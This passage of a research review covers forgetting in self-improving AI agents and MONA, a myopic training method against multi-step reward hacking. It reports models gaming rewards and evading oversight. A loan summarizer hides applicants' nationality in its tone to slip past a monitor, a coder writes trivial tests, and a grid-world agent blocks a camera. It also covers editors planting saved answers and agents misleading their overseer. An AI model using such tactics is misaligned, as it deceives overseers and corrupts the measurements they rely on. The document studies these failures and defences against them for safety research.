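A softer restriction allows any weight to move but charges more for the important ones. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) uses the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_{t-1,i})^2,$$

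where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_{t-1,i}$ is its value before the update, and $F_i$ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on it. The same framework discourages an agent from deleting useful skills, memories and steps in its workflow.

A loop can also reject harmful updates after training them. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL's code that does this. If an update lowers accuracy on earlier passages by more than a fixed limit, the gate scales the update down until the drop is within the limit, and rejects it if even a tenth of the update would lower accuracy too much. With a limit of 7 points, average accuracy rose from 33.5% before any updates to 38.5% after eight. This gain of 5 points per passage is smaller than the roughly 14 points that a single SEAL update gains on its own passage. STABLE's gain is also uncertain, with a standard error of perhaps 3 or 4 points,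 and Hoy and Celik did not run the same streams without the gate.

If the gate compares each update only with the model just before it, losses that are each within the budget can still add up. SCoL avoids this by always comparing accuracy on a passage with the accuracy right after that passage's own update. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) uses the same hidden set of problems to decide whether to accept each weight edit, and the edited model then writes the next edit. A fixed test like this protects only the abilities it covers.

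### Agents that must handle new tasks

Programs and instructions can lose earlier gains too, even though the model's weights never change. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested this with difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Three optimizers each had up to 200 trial runs to improve the same agent on 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues then added ten new tasks, tested the agents on all 22, and gave each optimizer another 200 runs to improve its agent on the full set.

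GEPA revised only the agent's prompt, and Meta-Harness revised the agent's code. The third optimizer, RELAI-VCL, could change either, and it rejected any revision that broke a task the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

Each agent attempted every task twice. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of successful attempts.

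| | 12 original tasks, after round one (of 24) | 10 new tasks, before training on them (of 20) | All 22, after round one (of 44) | All 22, after round two (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that gains compounded only with RELAI-VCL, but the counts are too small to support much confidence in that. RELAI-VCL gained two successful attempts in the second round, and GEPA's agent had one fewer than the original after the first. On the new tasks alone, Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL. RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the agent than the other methods could, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting regressions.

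The failures have plausible explanations. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and included lessons about particular tasks, which suggests overfitting. Meta-Harness's second round looks like a failure of selection. All its new candidates did worse than the existing agent, so keeping the existing agent would have avoided the drop.

GPT-5.5 wrote the revisions for all three optimizers without special training as an editor, so none of this is evidence against one-step training. The second-round scores covered all 22 tasks, including the earlier ones.

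Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, first improved a coding agent on one type of task and then continued with only another type. Meta-Harness raised the agent's success rate on bug fixes from 82% to 94%, but after five more rounds on adding features, the rate fell to 32%. When the later rounds were on writing tests instead, the agent lost nearly all its ability to fix bugs.

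Of the tasks that went from success to failure, Zhao and colleagues traced 87% to checks and reminders that suited only the newer type of task. For example, an agent revised for writing tests might refuse to submit anything else. This kind of forgetting should be easier to repair than knowledge lost from a model's weights, because a developer can make the check depend on the task. One of RELAI-VCL's accepted changes was a classifier for task types.

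Average scores can hide such failures. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that most updates to self-improving agents cause little forgetting but a few cause a lot. One method forgot less often than the baseline but had the largest average loss. In *SEAGym* (2026), an agent solved only 6 of 80 training tasks after one faulty change to its program, and 66 of the runs had errors. Rerunning a sample of old tasks before accepting each update would catch a failure that large, even if the editor's training reward had never included those tasks.

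## One-step training as a safeguard in MONA

Most developers of self-improvement loops treat ignoring later rounds as a drawback they accept to save compute, but it can also protect against reward gaming. If a score can be gamed, an editor that gets credit for later rounds may learn to set up an undeserved reward in the next round, for instance by breaking a program so that it can repair it. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains on single steps to prevent such strategies. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. In three experiments, the method prevented the gaming that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, but its measured reward was lower.

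### Multi-step reward hacking and the MONA update

Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when at least two steps must combine to earn the high return. Writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each visible test is a single-step hack. Writing trivial tests and then a trivial program that passes them is a multi-step hack, because the tests bring no benefit until the program exists.

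Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails when the overseer can't recognize the bad behavior. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Because Go defines winning exactly, a strategy that wins is good even if no one understands it. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy that people don't understand may score well only because it exploits a flaw in the reward.

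In the policy gradient, MONA changes only the weight on each action, replacing the later rewards with the overseer's approval:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \quad\text{becomes}\quad r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes it without seeing the action's results. An agent trained this way can still pursue distant goals, but it learns to do so only through steps whose purpose the overseer can see.

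The approval plays the same role as the ideal potential in reward shaping. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the best future reward obtainable. But the theorem concerns the measured reward, and if that can be gamed, an overseer who forecast it perfectly would approve of the gaming too. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action leads to good results, not just to high scores.

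A second theorem covers an overseer who predicts the reward a particular expert would earn after each action. MONA then does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because the agent picks the best action at every step, but it still judges an action's future value by what the expert would achieve afterward. A move like AlphaGo's would be hard to learn this way because human experts didn't see its value in advance.

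### Hiding an applicant's nationality

The loan experiment shows most clearly what MONA prevents and what it gives up. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a loan application and writes a summary that should omit the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. In the artificial dataset, the correct decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow predicts the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

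A separate model monitors the summary and deducts up to 1 for references to nationality. This penalty serves as the approval, and both training methods use the same rewards. The methods differ only in whether the summary also gets credit for the decision. The table shows the results for three kinds of summary, assuming that the best possible decision follows each one and that rewards are not discounted.

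| Summary | Credit under ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hints at nationality without alerting the monitor | 1.0 | 0 |
| States nationality, with the full penalty | 0 | −1 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide hints about nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its average reward rose above 0.4 while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002. For example, it praised the very low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that an English teacher with the same figures had very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationality, this model's reward dropped sharply.

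The MONA model's measured reward hardly changed after the swap. It averaged about 0.4, the most a model can earn without using nationality. This was 0.6 below a perfect score, equivalent to 30 percentage points of accuracy.

The monitor contributed little to this result. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid nationality in the summary's tone. They suspect Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality. The protection therefore came mainly from not rewarding the summary for the decision.

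MONA gives a neutral summary and a hint the same credit, so training doesn't encourage a model to start hinting, but it also doesn't correct a model that already does.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the coding experiment, the model writes ten tests from a problem description and then a program. A fixed model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's reward is the share of these tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

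After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA model's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests not used in training.

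MONA would not prevent a program from looking up the expected outputs, because that takes only one step. It also did not reward the model for broad tests. As in the loan task, it only removed the incentive to make the tests worse.

The third experiment uses a small grid world, Camera Dropbox, where plans can be longer. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how good each position is for a policy that pushes in only one box.

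Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took these final rates from the published data for agents trained with PPO.

| Percentage of episodes | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| One box, as intended | 7.7 | 99.9 |
| Camera blocked and both boxes pushed in | 91.5 | 0.0 |
| Task failed | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Before the penalty for moves, the hack earns 2 and the intended behavior earns 1, so MONA loses about half of the measured reward. MONA also removed the hack from a policy that always blocked the camera at the start of training. This was possible because the approval here favors the intended behavior.

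Without approval, an agent that looks only one move ahead usually fails, since almost every move brings only a penalty of 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also varied how many moves ahead the agent optimized. Longer horizons helped agents with poor or no approval finish the task, but beyond a certain length the agents began to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could optimize further ahead without doing so. In a real task, developers wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

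An experiment with two agents bidding in a series of auctions was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but went back to competing, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on actual outcomes. In a version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The trained model still got credit for only one step, but it learned to hint at nationality again because the frozen model responded to the summary's tone.

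Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
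| Finishes the task and measures the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Simple classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended behavior and of hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. The classifiers also learned from examples labeled as hacking, whereas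 MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't identify.

Heath did not retrain the original PPO agents, and no one seems to have independently repeated the language-model experiments. *Do models say what they learn?* adapts the loan task and trains a model with GRPO, but it has no MONA version for comparison.

### Objections to MONA

A model trained on single steps may still learn to think further ahead. If the overseer's approval accurately reflects long-term consequences, predicting those consequences is a good way to earn it. The model might then use that ability to pursue its own goals. Farquhar and colleagues cite a similar concern from Richard Ngo and accept that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behavior. An agent can also stumble on the setup for a hack and exploit it in a later step.

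MONA also leaves the agent an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. If the agent explains its action before receiving approval, a persuasive but false explanation is a single-step hack. The size of a step also matters, because a long step can contain an entire harmful plan. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an earlier essay on the same idea, treats isolating the AI while it thinks as an essential part of the approach.

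There is also the practical objection that developers can often patch a hack they can see, and if they can't see it, MONA just looks like a method with worse scores. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring, except where developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### How outer selection restores long-range incentives

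Even if every training step is short-sighted, developers may choose among the trained models by their results over a longer period. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this selection can favor behavior that the training step does not reward. Its simplest experiment is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

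| Reward now | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0 should therefore defect, even though always cooperating yields an average reward of 0 per round and always defecting yields −0.5. Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients did learn to defect.

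Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the discount factor stayed the same, but the agents now often cooperated, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

This happens partly because the outer loop covers more time than a training step. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a different outer loop that maximized total reward over several rounds, and it also produced cooperation. When that loop covered only one round, the cooperation disappeared.

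Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every round by their latest reward. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its latest reward. Suppose a population has nine constant defectors and one constant cooperator. The cooperator's latest reward is 0 and each defector's is −0.5, so selection copies the cooperator, even though each training step pushes that agent toward defection.

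The same thing happened in a simulated news service. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning what users like or by changing the users until they are easier to predict. In the simulation, showing an article increases interest in its topic and drives away users who dislike it. Population-based training made 20 recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Some change in users is built into the simulation, so the result concerns only the extra change from selection.

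Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to another copy of the environment at every step, so a different agent inherits the results of its actions. This brought cooperation close to its level without selection in most versions of the dilemma, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and selection at every step. Context swapping did not work well in the news service.

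Later papers offer only indirect evidence. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) argues that evolution in a population favors the ability to learn, which brings benefits only over time. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) describes an outer loop that failed to restore long-range planning. It adjusted the agent's discount factor, starting at 0.95, but evaluated the results with value estimates based on that same factor, so it could not raise the factor and ended up with a short-sighted policy. An outer loop therefore restores long-range incentives only if the measure it uses reflects long-range results.

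### What this implies for self-improvement loops

No study seems to have tested MONA, or the effect found by Krueger and colleagues, on an editor in a self-improvement loop, so applying them there is inference. Suppose an editor that rewrites a harness could save the answers to the scoring questions in one round and add code to look them up in the next. Saving the answers doesn't raise the score by itself, so one-step training wouldn't reward it, but training that credits an edit for scores in later rounds would.

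One-step training still rewards the hack if the editor can save the answers and look them up in a single revision. In-context reward hacking of the kind seen with COBALT also takes only one revision. If a harness with saved answers accidentally gets into the pool of starting states, training can reward the editor for learning to use them.

Choosing among editor checkpoints by their scores after 25 rounds would weaken the protection further. A checkpoint that sometimes saves answers would tend to score higher and be chosen, even though no training step rewarded it for doing so. Selection would also favor checkpoints that make edits with useful later effects, like edit B in the earlier example. Selecting on whole loops can therefore recover some of the performance that one-step training loses, but it also brings back some of the risk.

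How much risk returns probably depends on how often developers select. Picking one of eight checkpoints once provides at most three bits of information, far less than thousands of scored revisions provide. Repeated selection is more powerful. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an outer loop that changes the procedure for improving harnesses based on how quickly and how well K rounds of improvement go. A one-step reward inside such a loop would offer much less protection, because the outer loop directly optimizes results over many rounds.

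If developers chose Exploratory Iteration's checkpoints by total clipped reward, they would favor an editor that keeps breaking and repairing programs. Choosing by the final score on fixed held-out tests would not favor this habit, but it could still favor hacks that those tests miss.

Most self-improvement loops also lack the overseer approval that MONA uses. Accuracy on 50 problems is only an immediate reward. If edit A scores 0.15 higher than edit B, an overseer who read both edits could still rank B first by judging its prospects to be better by more than 0.15. Running the next round to measure those prospects would also put B first, but the approval would then depend on outcomes, as in the version of the loan experiment where the hints returned.

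Edits to instructions suit this kind of oversight because people can read them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GEPA to evolve instructions for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model based on an automatic judge's scores, and compares this with reinforcement learning on the same model. When a response contains a hack, a second check determines whether the instructions or the model's reasoning openly describe it. An overseer could reject instructions that describe a hack before the model uses them. But training an editor can take thousands of rewrites, too many for people to read carefully. A model would probably have to give most of the approvals, and the editor could learn to mislead that model.
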